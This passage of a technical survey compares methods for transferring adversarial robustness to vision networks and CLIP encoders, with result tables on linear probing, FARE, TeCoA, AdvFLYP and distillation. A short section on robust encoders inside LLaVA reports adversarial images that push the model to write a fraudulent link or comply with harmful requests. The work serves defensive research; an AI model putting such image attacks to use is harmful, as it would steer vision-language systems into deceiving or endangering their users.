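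Ordinary pretraining on a larger dataset did not substitute for robust pretraining when Hua and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned every layer of a vision transformer on Caltech-256. The model reached 36.68% robust accuracy when it started from robust ImageNet weights and 25.91% when it started from ordinary ImageNet weights. It reached 5.29% when it started from an openly available version of CLIP, which had been trained without adversarial examples on far more images and captions.

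### Why it helps to train the last layer first

Linear probing gave the most robust network on Caltech-256 and the least robust on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues attribute this difference to how well the frozen features suit the target task. Across five datasets and 51 training runs, the closer linear probing came to full fine-tuning in clean accuracy after clean training, the better it compared in robustness after adversarial training (correlation 0.896). An engineer can therefore do two clean training runs, one with each method, to check whether linear probing is likely to be enough, and these runs take little compute.

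Robust linear initialization (RoLI) combines linear probing with full fine-tuning. It first trains the last layer on adversarial examples with all other layers frozen, then adversarially fine-tunes the whole network. Usually the last layer starts with random weights, so its class scores are meaningless at first, and the early gradients change the features before the last layer has learned to use them. After linear probing, the features already serve the new task and need only small corrections. Consistent with this, the best learning rates for full fine-tuning were five to ten times lower with RoLI than with a random start.

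With full fine-tuning of Swin, RoLI raised average robust accuracy on five datasets from 40.04% to 46.25% and clean accuracy from 76.28% to 84.01%. The gains averaged 2.44 points in robust accuracy and 3.88 points in clean accuracy across full fine-tuning and three less resource-intensive methods.

Stanford Dogs has a large influence on these averages. Without it, RoLI's average gain in robust accuracy with full fine-tuning falls from 6.2 points to 2.6. On this dataset, full fine-tuning reached 24.79% robust accuracy from a random last layer and 45.57% with RoLI. But the linear probe alone had already reached 45.45%, with the same clean accuracy, so fine-tuning the other layers added almost nothing. This transfer is unusually easy because the pictures in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet.

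The dog experiments also show that a linear probe cannot add much protection against attacks larger than those its source network learned to resist, even when the probe is trained on the larger attacks. The source network had trained against a budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack at that budget, the linear probe kept 73.5% accuracy, and the adapter version, trained from a random last layer, kept 68.5%. At 8/255 the adapter version did better, with 36.3% accuracy compared with 30.9% for the probe.

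RoLI requires two rounds of adversarial training. Training the last layer on clean images first takes less compute and gives some of the same benefit. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy after full adversarial fine-tuning was 49.13% starting from a random last layer, 52.85% from one trained on clean images, and 55.42% with RoLI. On CIFAR-10, training the last layer on clean images gained only 0.2 points over a random one.

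### Clean accuracy, detection and segmentation

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reports that robust networks transfer better, but this refers only to accuracy on clean pictures. With frozen features, the best robust source network reached 95.50% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.29% for the best ordinary one. With all layers fine-tuned, the figures were 98.70% and 97.72%. On other datasets the differences were mostly smaller, and with all layers fine-tuned the two kinds of network were about equal on pictures of cars, flowers and pets.

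The most useful amount of source robustness varied by dataset. The best source networks had trained against an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, while the best budgets for the other datasets were roughly ten times smaller. The researchers suspected that this was due to image detail, because a robust network is insensitive to small differences that may be needed to tell two aircraft apart, for example. When they shrank all the pictures to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the other datasets behaved much like CIFAR.

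Hua and colleagues' Swin network, which had almost no robustness on CIFAR-10 after clean fine-tuning of all its layers, had 98.66% clean accuracy there.

Two of the studies report conflicting results on clean accuracy. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* found that an ordinary ImageNet network gave a better CIFAR-10 probe than a robust one, 90.49% against 88.33%. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* found the opposite, with an ordinary ResNet50 reaching 78.16% and one trained against an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reaching 93.35%. The results differ most for the ordinary networks, which shared an architecture, so the conflict probably comes from differences in training.

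Robust source networks can also serve as the backbone, or starting point, for object detection, which locates objects in a picture, and segmentation, which outlines objects or labels every pixel. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* found that the best robust backbones detected and outlined objects better than ordinary ones, again on clean pictures.

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested robustness to 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, rather than to adversarial attacks. They fine-tuned every layer of four ResNet50 backbones that had been adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 5. The backbone with the smallest budget resisted corruption best on ImageNet, but after fine-tuning for detection or segmentation, it lost the largest share of its performance under corruption. The backbones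 with larger budgets lost less but did worse on clean pictures. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training of the backbone does not help robustness transfer, though the smaller losses at larger budgets could support a milder conclusion.

They found that the design of the backbone mattered more. An ordinary Swin transformer kept more of its performance under corruption than ResNet50s trained specifically to withstand it. They suggest this is because fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but doesn't change the architecture. Neither study attacked a detector or a segmentation model, so we don't yet know whether this holds for adversarial attacks.

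### Recent methods and attackers who know the backbone

Most public networks are not robust. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) aims to make better use of them by varying the perturbation budget on a schedule during adversarial fine-tuning, which usually applies the full budget throughout. Other work aims to do the adversarial training once and reuse the result for every task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that this is possible for a simplified transformer and artificial data, with some loss of clean accuracy. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still describes preserving robustness through fine-tuning as an open challenge for the networks that engineers use.

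Reusing a public backbone also carries a security risk, because anyone can download the backbone and fine-tuning often leaves much of it unchanged. Keeping the fine-tuned network private may therefore protect it less than a company expects. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that attackers who knew only the backbone were nearly as successful as attackers with full knowledge of the network, across different datasets and ways of fine-tuning.

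*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) starts from such attackers and aims to tune a public backbone once so that it stays robust on many tasks without losing clean accuracy. Keeping the last layer secret offers little protection, so even for a private model it is safer to rely on robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the whole network, which is what PGD and AutoAttack normally measure.

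## Zero-shot tests of robust vision-language encoders

Even linear probing trains one layer on images from the target task. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, doesn't need that layer, because a user can describe the new classes in words.

CLIP consists of an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which turn a picture and a piece of text into feature lists of the same length. Its developers trained both on about 400 million captioned images so that the features of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. To classify a picture x, the user writes a sentence $t_k$ for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

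$$s_k(x)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_k)\|}$$

Dividing the similarities by a temperature and applying a softmax turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 become 99.3% and 0.7%, so a small change in the direction of the image features can change the answer.

Classifying this way, with no training images from the target task, is called zero-shot classification. To test robustness transfer, researchers fine-tune the image encoder on adversarial images from one dataset, leave the text encoder unchanged, and attack the model on other datasets. Ordinary CLIP has almost no robustness, so any they find must come from the source training. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, measured its accuracy across 14 datasets as 62.03% on clean images and 0.05% under AutoAttack at 1/255. (All budgets in this section are in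 ℓ∞.) The test is easier than it sounds, though, because many target datasets contain the same kinds of object as ImageNet, the usual source.

### TeCoA: matching attacked images to class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. It is ordinary adversarial training with class names in place of a last layer. For an ImageNet picture of class y, the loss is

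$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp(s_y(x+\delta)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(s_k(x+\delta)/\tau)}$$

The method was more than 31 points more robust than ordinary CLIP, averaged over ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) note in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* that the original training used only two PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

TeCoA's loss preserves only the match between pictures and the ImageNet class names. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out that training can still change how pictures relate to other text, as well as the magnitude of the feature vector. When they trained a large CLIP encoder with TeCoA at 2/255, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, but the average on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%. Changing the magnitude doesn't harm classification, because cosine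 similarity ignores it, but larger models that take CLIP's raw features as input may depend on it.

### FARE: keeping the original features

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) to avoid both problems. It uses neither labels nor text. With $f_0$ as the original encoder, the loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

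As in Adversarially Robust Distillation with an ordinary teacher, the robustness comes from attacking the student during training.

Keeping the features close also keeps every image-text similarity close. For any text t,

$$\big|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\le\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2$$

Suppose the original features have length 10 and the new ones lie 0.1 away. Then no similarity can change by more than 0.02, so the class at 0.30 stays ahead of the class at 0.25. The inequality holds for any two feature lists, so it also applies when f receives the attacked image. If the loss were small enough for every allowed change, an attacked image would get the same answer that the original CLIP gives for the clean one, whatever the classes. Training can't guarantee this, because PGD may miss the worst change and the loss may be larger on images unlike those in ImageNet.

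FARE preserved clean accuracy much better than TeCoA in the same experiment, averaging 67.0% on the 13 datasets. Their robust accuracy at 2/255 was about equal (43.1% against 43.6%). When Schlarmann and colleagues trained and tested both at 4/255, FARE had a robust accuracy of 32.4% and TeCoA 31.9%. That difference comes entirely from one dataset of tissue images with two classes, on which even ordinary CLIP is close to chance accuracy. Without it, both methods average about 31%.

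### AdvFLYP: matching attacked images to captions

AdvFLYP, the method of Xing and colleagues, continues CLIP's original training with adversarial images. It uses one million captioned pictures from the web, in batches of N = 256. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between attacked image i and caption j. The model matches image i to its own caption with probability $p_i$, and caption i to its own image with probability $q_i$:

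$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}$$

The loss is the average of $-\tfrac12(\log p_i+\log q_i)$ over the batch. PGD perturbs all the images in a batch together to raise this loss, and training then lowers it. This is meant to preserve the broad match between images and language, whereas TeCoA preserves the match between images and a thousand class names.

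Because web captions are noisy, a regularised version adds two penalties, one on the features and one on the probabilities over captions. Each compares the tuned encoder's output for an attacked image with its own output for the clean image and with the original CLIP's output for the attacked image. The feature penalty raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50%, and the probability penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255 from 34.94% to 37.40%.

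The next table gives averages over the 14 datasets. Robust accuracy is also averaged over three attacks: PGD, an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss, and AutoAttack. Xing and colleagues trained AdvFLYP at 1/255.

| Encoder | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.03% | 2.35% | 0.34% | 0.21% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 22.08% | 4.74% | 0.64% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.00% | 17.71% | 4.09% |
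| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.61% | 20.07% | 5.87% |
| AdvFLYP, regularised | 55.84% | 38.39% | 21.69% | 5.93% |

AdvFLYP lowers clean accuracy by 7.8 points, or by 6.2 with regularisation. Its robustness falls quickly as the perturbation budget grows, and under AutoAttack alone its robust accuracy is only about 4% at 4/255. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is twice that and eight times 1/255. These figures can't be compared with the robust accuracies of around 50% in earlier sections.

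Accuracy also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Under attacks of size 1/255, the regularised version was 78.69% accurate on STL-10, which has ten classes of common animals and vehicles. Its accuracy was only 6.34% on aircraft models and 12.27% on satellite pictures, the latter barely better than guessing among ten classes. Clean accuracy on those two datasets was already low (16.80% and 24.43%), so robustness transferred best where CLIP was already accurate and the objects resembled those in ImageNet.

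The captions seem to matter more than the web pictures. Xing and colleagues used another model to caption each ImageNet picture, then applied their regularised method to those pairs. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 36.93%, compared with 37.74% for web data and 33.89% for PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA that keeps predictions close to those of the original CLIP. Using the contrastive loss with plain class names brought no improvement.

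### Larger budgets and a newer comparison

The encoders in the table were unlikely to be robust at 4/255 because they weren't trained for it. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) trained a separate encoder for each budget and tested it at that budget with two of AutoAttack's attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, both averaged over ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

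| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.31% / 38.43% | 49.20% / 26.33% | 42.87% / 18.87% | 37.45% / 13.95% |
| FARE | 61.90% / 38.66% | 57.09% / 29.34% | 52.46% / 22.80% | 47.74% / 17.88% |
| TRAG | 63.66% / 44.39% | 59.60% / 35.09% | 56.35% / 28.12% | 54.55% / 22.18% |

TRAG, their own method, combines TeCoA's loss with a refined version of FARE's. FARE penalises changes in the features equally in every direction. TRAG penalises them most in the directions in which the text encoder's output moves when its input changes slightly, since those directions probably carry differences in meaning. With the same training procedure at 2/255, replacing the equal penalty with this one raised robust accuracy only from 34.44% to 35.09%. Most of TRAG's lead over FARE therefore comes from other parts of the training, such as adding TeCoA's loss.

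FARE is more robust than TeCoA here but far less robust in Xing and colleagues' experiments. AdvFLYP's ranking is also unsettled. When Cui and colleagues trained several methods on a different set of captioned images, AdvFLYP had 28.98% robust accuracy at 2/255 and FARE had 30.14%. Differences in training settings probably explain these reversals, so a lead of a few points in one comparison is weak evidence that a method is better.

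Results disagree more sharply for TGA-ZSR, which tries to keep the encoder's attention on the part of the image that the class name describes. At 1/255, Xing and colleagues measured 37.93% accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, a typical sign of gradient masking. Cui and colleagues trained the model themselves and measured 29.32% at 2/255, a larger perturbation. Both of their attacks follow gradients, so they could have missed masking, but the difference in training could also explain the result.

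Robustness to adversarial changes doesn't imply robustness to natural ones. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering under difficult natural variation, and adversarially robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### Robust encoders inside larger models

Many models that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image encoder. In LLaVA, a small connecting network passes the encoder's features to a language model, which writes the answer. An engineer can replace the encoder with a robust one and leave everything else unchanged if the new features are close enough to the old ones.

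Schlarmann and colleagues made this swap with encoders trained at 4/255. They scored captions for COCO's everyday photographs with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and scored answers to VQAv2 questions by accuracy.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
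| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

The swap thus preserves a good deal of robustness on tasks that neither encoder was trained for. FARE's advantage is mainly in clean performance, as expected from its loss.

Zero-shot classification is a poor guide to which encoder will work best in a vision-language model. In Cui and colleagues' tests of the same large encoder design at 2/255, AGFT, which matches the original CLIP's predictions, was more robust than FARE in classification (46.78% against 45.03%). But inside LLaVA, AGFT's COCO caption score under attack was 38.43, compared with 70.05 for FARE and 73.47 for TRAG. Matching CLIP's predictions over a list of class names evidently doesn't preserve everything the language model uses.

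In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add captions to FARE's feature loss. Their method pulls each attacked image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They report better robustness than FARE in classification, captioning and question answering. Waseda and colleagues' method also combines features with captions. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, it scored 71.31 on attacked COCO images, only slightly higher than FARE.

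In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model write a chosen sentence, such as one containing a link to a fraudulent website. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 attack steps. Every attack succeeded against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, but none succeeded at that budget with the FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 4/255.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested images crafted to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With perturbations of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests when using the ordinary CLIP encoder and 15 when using the robust FARE encoder. With unaltered images, it complied with 12 using CLIP and 13 using FARE. FARE removed most of the attack's effect but couldn't make the language model refuse requests it already accepted. They call this test preliminary because stronger attacks may follow.

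At 8/255, much of this protection disappears. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that targeted attacks on LLaVA with a FARE encoder again largely succeeded. Under the strongest untargeted attack in the paper, the model's average caption score fell from 87.56 to 13.03 and its answer accuracy from 48.54% to 14.19%. Malik and colleagues trained the rest of LLaVA around each encoder, so these figures don't come from swapping the encoder alone.

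An encoder of the same size, adversarially pretrained on web images and captions, did far better in that setting, with a caption score of 41.57 and 25.92% answer accuracy under the same attack. Malik and colleagues conclude that staying close to CLIP's original features limits how robust FARE can become. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the better encoder also had adversarial training on a much larger scale.

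They then trained LLaVA itself on adversarial images. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, clean performance dropped sharply and performance under the strongest attack fell to zero. With the web-pretrained robust encoder frozen, answer accuracy under attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2% and the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5. Training the encoder too reduced the caption score to 35.1. Further training can damage robust features even when it uses adversarial examples, as it can in robust image classifiers.

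### Defences meant to last across tasks

FARE is a persistent defence in the sense that one round of tuning protects many later uses. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* proposes ZePAD, which is meant to do the same without reducing accuracy on clean images. ZePAD adversarially tunes two public encoders pre-trained with different methods, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the other. It trains a third encoder only on the user's clean images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD bases its decision on the classifiers' confidence, which should be highest for the clean encoder on ordinary images and for the tuned encoders on attacked ones.

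With encoders first trained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose from 63.09% to 73.41% on a 20-class ImageNet subset but barely changed on CIFAR-10 itself. The largest gain in robustness was 73.86%. Much of the improvement in clean accuracy probably comes from the third encoder, which learns from the target images. The adversarial tuning in these clean-accuracy tests also used the target dataset, so the tests don't show that a single tuning works for many tasks.

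ZePAD's attacker is also weaker than FARE's, because they know only the public encoder. Someone with access to the whole defended model could instead attack the clean encoder, which has no adversarial training, and try to make it confidently wrong. ZePAD's robustness figures therefore aren't comparable to those of FARE or TeCoA, which come from attacks on the defended model itself.

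## Experiments that vary data and computing power

Transferring robustness is most useful to someone with too few images or too little computing power to train a robust network directly. In most of the experiments so far, every method had a full training set and as much training time as it needed. Reducing either the data or the training time changes which method works best.

### Why robust learning needs more data

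In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. Their proof uses artificial data in which each "picture" is a list of d numbers. The classes y = +1 and y = −1 have opposite averages, θ and −θ, and every picture is its class average plus random noise z:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

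The vector θ has length √d. The noise level σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), so the noise in any single number of a picture can be much larger than the signal. One labelled picture (x, y) is enough for ordinary learning, because the noise mostly cancels out over many numbers. A linear classifier with weights yx makes at most 1% errors with high probability.

An attack doesn't cancel out in this way. An attacker who can change each number by ε can shift a linear output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise in the weights makes that sum large. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 and σ = 5. With one training picture, the output for a picture of class +1 is about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But the absolute weights add up to about 40,700, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower the output by about 20,300, which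 is enough to reverse the answer. Averaging 25 training pictures reduces the noise in the weights to a fifth. The same attack then lowers the output by only about 5,800, which is too little to change the answer.

In general, averaging n pictures leaves noise of σ/√n in each weight, so the attack shifts the output by roughly εdσ/√n. Keeping this below d takes about ε²σ² pictures, which grows with √d when σ is at its upper limit. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of this order is enough for small budgets, and that no learning method can manage with many fewer:

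$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\text{robust error of nearly } \tfrac12$$

A CIFAR picture has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. These figures show how the problem grows with image size, but they aren't forecasts of how much more data a network needs, because real pictures don't follow this model.

The lower bound assumes that the learner's only information about θ comes from the n pictures. A robust teacher or source network adds information from other data, so the bound doesn't rule out robust learning from a few pictures by transfer.

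The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every number is either +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one training picture is again enough. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

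Their experiments agree with the theory. An adversarially trained wide residual network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly even under attack, yet its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so robustness generalised much less well than clean accuracy. They also trained networks on progressively smaller subsets of three datasets, including SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

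### Transfer to small datasets

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* tested transfer with little data by reducing the number of CIFAR-100 images per class. It compared three ways to get a robust classifier: adversarial training from scratch, adversarial fine-tuning of a robust ImageNet network, and training a linear probe on that network's frozen features using only clean images.

With very few images per class, the linear probe had the highest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under PGD-20. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust than the probe, while the probe remained more accurate on clean images. Adversarial training from scratch did worse than adversarial fine-tuning on both measures. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, except that with enough data adversarial fine-tuning also had a higher average of clean and PGD-20 accuracy than the probe.

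This pattern fits the theory. A probe trains only the last layer, so it has few parameters to fit to the new images, and its robustness comes from features learned on more than a million ImageNet pictures. Adversarial fine-tuning can adapt those features, but it needs enough images for its robustness to generalize to test images. Training the probe also takes about a third as much computation, because adversarial fine-tuning ran a three-step attack on every batch.

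Few-shot learning is a more extreme case, in which a network has to learn each new class from a handful of labelled pictures. Goldblum and colleagues point to adversarial querying, a meta-learning method for robust few-shot learning. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn another one quickly.

Feature matching can also reduce the data a student needs. Awais and colleagues trained students on random fractions of CIFAR-10 with MixACM, which matches a robust teacher's channel activations. Using 30% of the images, or about 1,500 per class, a student matched both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the whole dataset. However, their CIFAR-10 teachers were public robust networks for the same task, so the teacher had probably been trained on the images withheld from the student. The result is useful to someone who has a robust network but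 only part of its training data. It doesn't show that 15,000 images are enough to produce that much robustness without a robust teacher.

### Clean accuracy with few images

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed measurements of transfer to small datasets, but they measured only clean accuracy. They took ResNet50s trained on ImageNet, either ordinarily or adversarially, and retrained the last three blocks and the classification layer on clean images. They averaged up to 20 runs for each dataset size. The table compares the ordinary network with one trained against an ℓ2 budget of 3.

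| Target images | CIFAR-10, ordinary source | CIFAR-10, robust source | SVHN, ordinary source | SVHN, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.49% | 51.89% | 23.50% | 37.90% |
| 400 | 66.84% | 71.65% | 37.30% | 61.97% |
| 1,600 | 79.74% | 83.76% | 62.14% | 77.84% |
| 3,200 | 83.77% | 87.56% | 74.31% | 85.55% |
| 6,400 | 87.28% | 90.91% | 82.63% | 90.46% |
| All | 95.36% | 95.86% | 95.33% | 96.02% |

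On house numbers, the robust source network did about as well with 400 training images as the ordinary one did with 1,600. On CIFAR-10, it needed about half as many images as the ordinary one. The advantage nearly disappeared with the full datasets, and a network trained from scratch on all the house numbers beat both, with 96.53% accuracy.

A source network can also be too robust for a large target dataset. The network trained against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 did better than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 with 1,600 images (81.10%) but worse with the full set (94.58%).

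Utrera and colleagues suggest that robust networks learn quickly because they rely more on shapes and less on textures. They also trained classifiers on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images and estimated which training image most influenced each prediction. With the robust source, that image belonged to the same class as the test image 78.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% with the ordinary source. Retraining nine convolutional layers on clean images may well have removed some of the source's robustness, but they did not test the finished classifiers against attacks.

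### Copying a network without its training data

Sometimes a company can share a robust network but not the pictures it was trained on, for example because they are private. *Out of Thin Air* (2023) introduced the task of distilling robustness without those pictures. The usual solution is to train a generator, a second network that produces pictures to train the student on.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the typical components in *FERD*. The generator receives a class label and learns to produce pictures that the teacher assigns to that class. It also learns to produce pictures on which teacher and student disagree, since the student can learn the most from those. A third loss term makes the pictures' feature statistics match the averages stored in the teacher's batch-normalization layers, which summarise the original data. The student then trains on attacked versions of the generated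 pictures.

Methods differ in the images they generate and the teachers they use. DFHL (2024) generates images for which the output probabilities are spread over many classes, because these images trace the boundaries between classes more completely. DERD (2024) trains the student with a clean teacher and a robust teacher on the same generated images, and coordinates their gradients so that neither teacher dominates.

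*FERD* addresses a side effect of this kind of copying. Robust networks resist attack better on some classes than on others, and students distilled without the original data showed the same pattern as their teacher, with larger gaps. The generators had produced equal numbers of pictures for every class, so *FERD* instead produces more for the weaker ones. To find these, it attacks the generated pictures and measures, for each class, how far the teacher's highest score for a wrong class exceeds its score for the right one. A softmax turns the class averages into shares of the next pictures. If three classes had averages of 1, 0 and 0, the weakest would get 58% of the pictures and the others 21% each. The method also spreads the training attacks over all the wrong classes, so the student doesn't learn to resist only the most common mistakes.

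For a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10, this improved robust accuracy on the weakest class by 15.1% under a one-step attack, 2.7% under PGD-20 and 6.4% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is the most reliable, and it is much smaller than the one-step gain. It covers only one class, so it doesn't show how much overall robustness a student loses without the original images.

### How much time a teacher saves

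Vaishnavi and colleagues timed Robust Representation Matching (RRM), their feature-matching method, for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, using one GPU. The attack was self-adjusting PGD with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

| How the ResNet50 trained | Minutes | Minutes including teacher | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1,808 | – | 85.50% | 48.38% |
| Sped-up adversarial training | 193 | – | 83.73% | 50.47% |
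| Adversarial training with reused gradients | 58 | – | 77.74% | 45.20% |
| RRM, VGG11 teacher | 30 | 58 | 76.17% | 49.30% |
| RRM, ResNet18 teacher | 32 | 92 | 80.32% | 48.67% |

RRM is about 58 times faster than standard adversarial training, but most of that speedup doesn't come from transfer. Lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer passes through the data make adversarial training 9.4 times faster on their own, and RRM uses the same kind of improvements. Compared with this sped-up adversarial training, RRM is about six times faster but has lower clean and robust accuracy.

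RRM's advantage shrinks further when the teacher's training time is counted. With the VGG11 teacher, RRM is 3.3 times faster than sped-up adversarial training, and with the ResNet18 teacher it is 2.1 times faster. RRM with the VGG11 teacher takes as long as the version of adversarial training that reuses gradients, but its student is four points more robust.

The number of students needed to repay the cost of a teacher follows from three times. If the teacher takes T minutes, each student R minutes and direct training D minutes, then n students save time when T + nR < nD, or

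$$n > \frac{T}{D-R}$$

The VGG11 teacher took about 28 minutes to train and the ResNet18 about 60. Compared with sped-up adversarial training, transfer saves time overall once the number of students, n, exceeds 28/(193 − 30) = 0.17 for the VGG11 and 60/(193 − 32) = 0.37 for the ResNet18, so one student is enough with either teacher. Compared with the version that reuses gradients, the thresholds are 0.98 and 2.25, so the VGG11 barely saves time with one student and the ResNet18 needs three. Even if the teacher takes as long to train as a student trained directly, transfer saves time by the second student, provided each student takes less than half as long to train through transfer as directly.

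These calculations assume that the student is worth having, which is less obvious given the teachers' results. The ResNet18 teacher had 82.60% clean and 51.30% robust accuracy, both higher than its ResNet50 student's, although the teacher was tested against a slightly weaker attack. An engineer who could use the ResNet18 would gain nothing from this transfer. The VGG11 student is a better argument for transfer, since its robust accuracy was five points higher than its teacher's and its clean accuracy was almost as high.

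This problem is worse on Restricted-ImageNet, where the teacher was an AlexNet that took about 33 hours to train. The same PGD attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, was applied to all networks.

| Network | Hours | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet teacher | 33 | 87.67% | 75.24% |
| ResNet50, direct adversarial training | 254 | 95.47% | 84.36% |
| ResNet50, RRM | 14 | 88.19% | 67.90% |
| VGG16, direct adversarial training | 400 | 92.40% | 80.91% |
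| VGG16, RRM | 33 | 87.86% | 73.30% |

For the ResNet50, RRM is over 18 times faster than direct training, or 5.4 times faster when the teacher's training time is included. By the formula, training a teacher therefore saves time even for a single student. But both students are less robust than the AlexNet and hardly more accurate on clean images. The time saved is useful only to someone who needs one of the larger architectures for another reason and can accept robust accuracy 8 to 16 points lower than direct training would give.

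### Cheaper attacks during distillation

Goldblum and colleagues tested Fast-ARD, a faster version of Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) that borrows the technique of reusing gradients. It shows the student each batch m times in a row and reduces the number of passes through the dataset by a factor of m. Each backward pass yields both the gradient for updating the weights and the gradient for improving the attack. The table gives results for a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255. All distilled models used the WideResNet trained with TRADES as their teacher.

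| How the MobileNetV2 trained | Hours | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 41.1 | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| ARD | 41.1 | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| Fast-ARD, m = 4 | 5.2 | 83.51% | 37.07% |
| Fast-ARD, m = 8 | 5.1 | 76.38% | 36.85% |
| Copying the teacher on clean images | 5.1 | 85.60% | 21.69% |

Fast-ARD takes one-eighth of the time of full ARD, but its robust accuracy is 13 points lower. The teacher improves robust accuracy more when computing power is limited than it does in full ARD. Without a teacher, adversarial training with reused gradients reached only 23.13% for m = 4 and 27.96% for m = 8, so the teacher added 14 and 9 points, respectively.

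A less drastic way to save time is to shorten the attack in ordinary ARD. With four attack steps instead of ten, the student reached 84.28% clean and 46.49% robust accuracy. It was almost as robust as after full adversarial training and nearly four points more accurate on clean images. Each update then takes about five passes through the student instead of eleven, which should cut training time by roughly half.

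### Training many students at once

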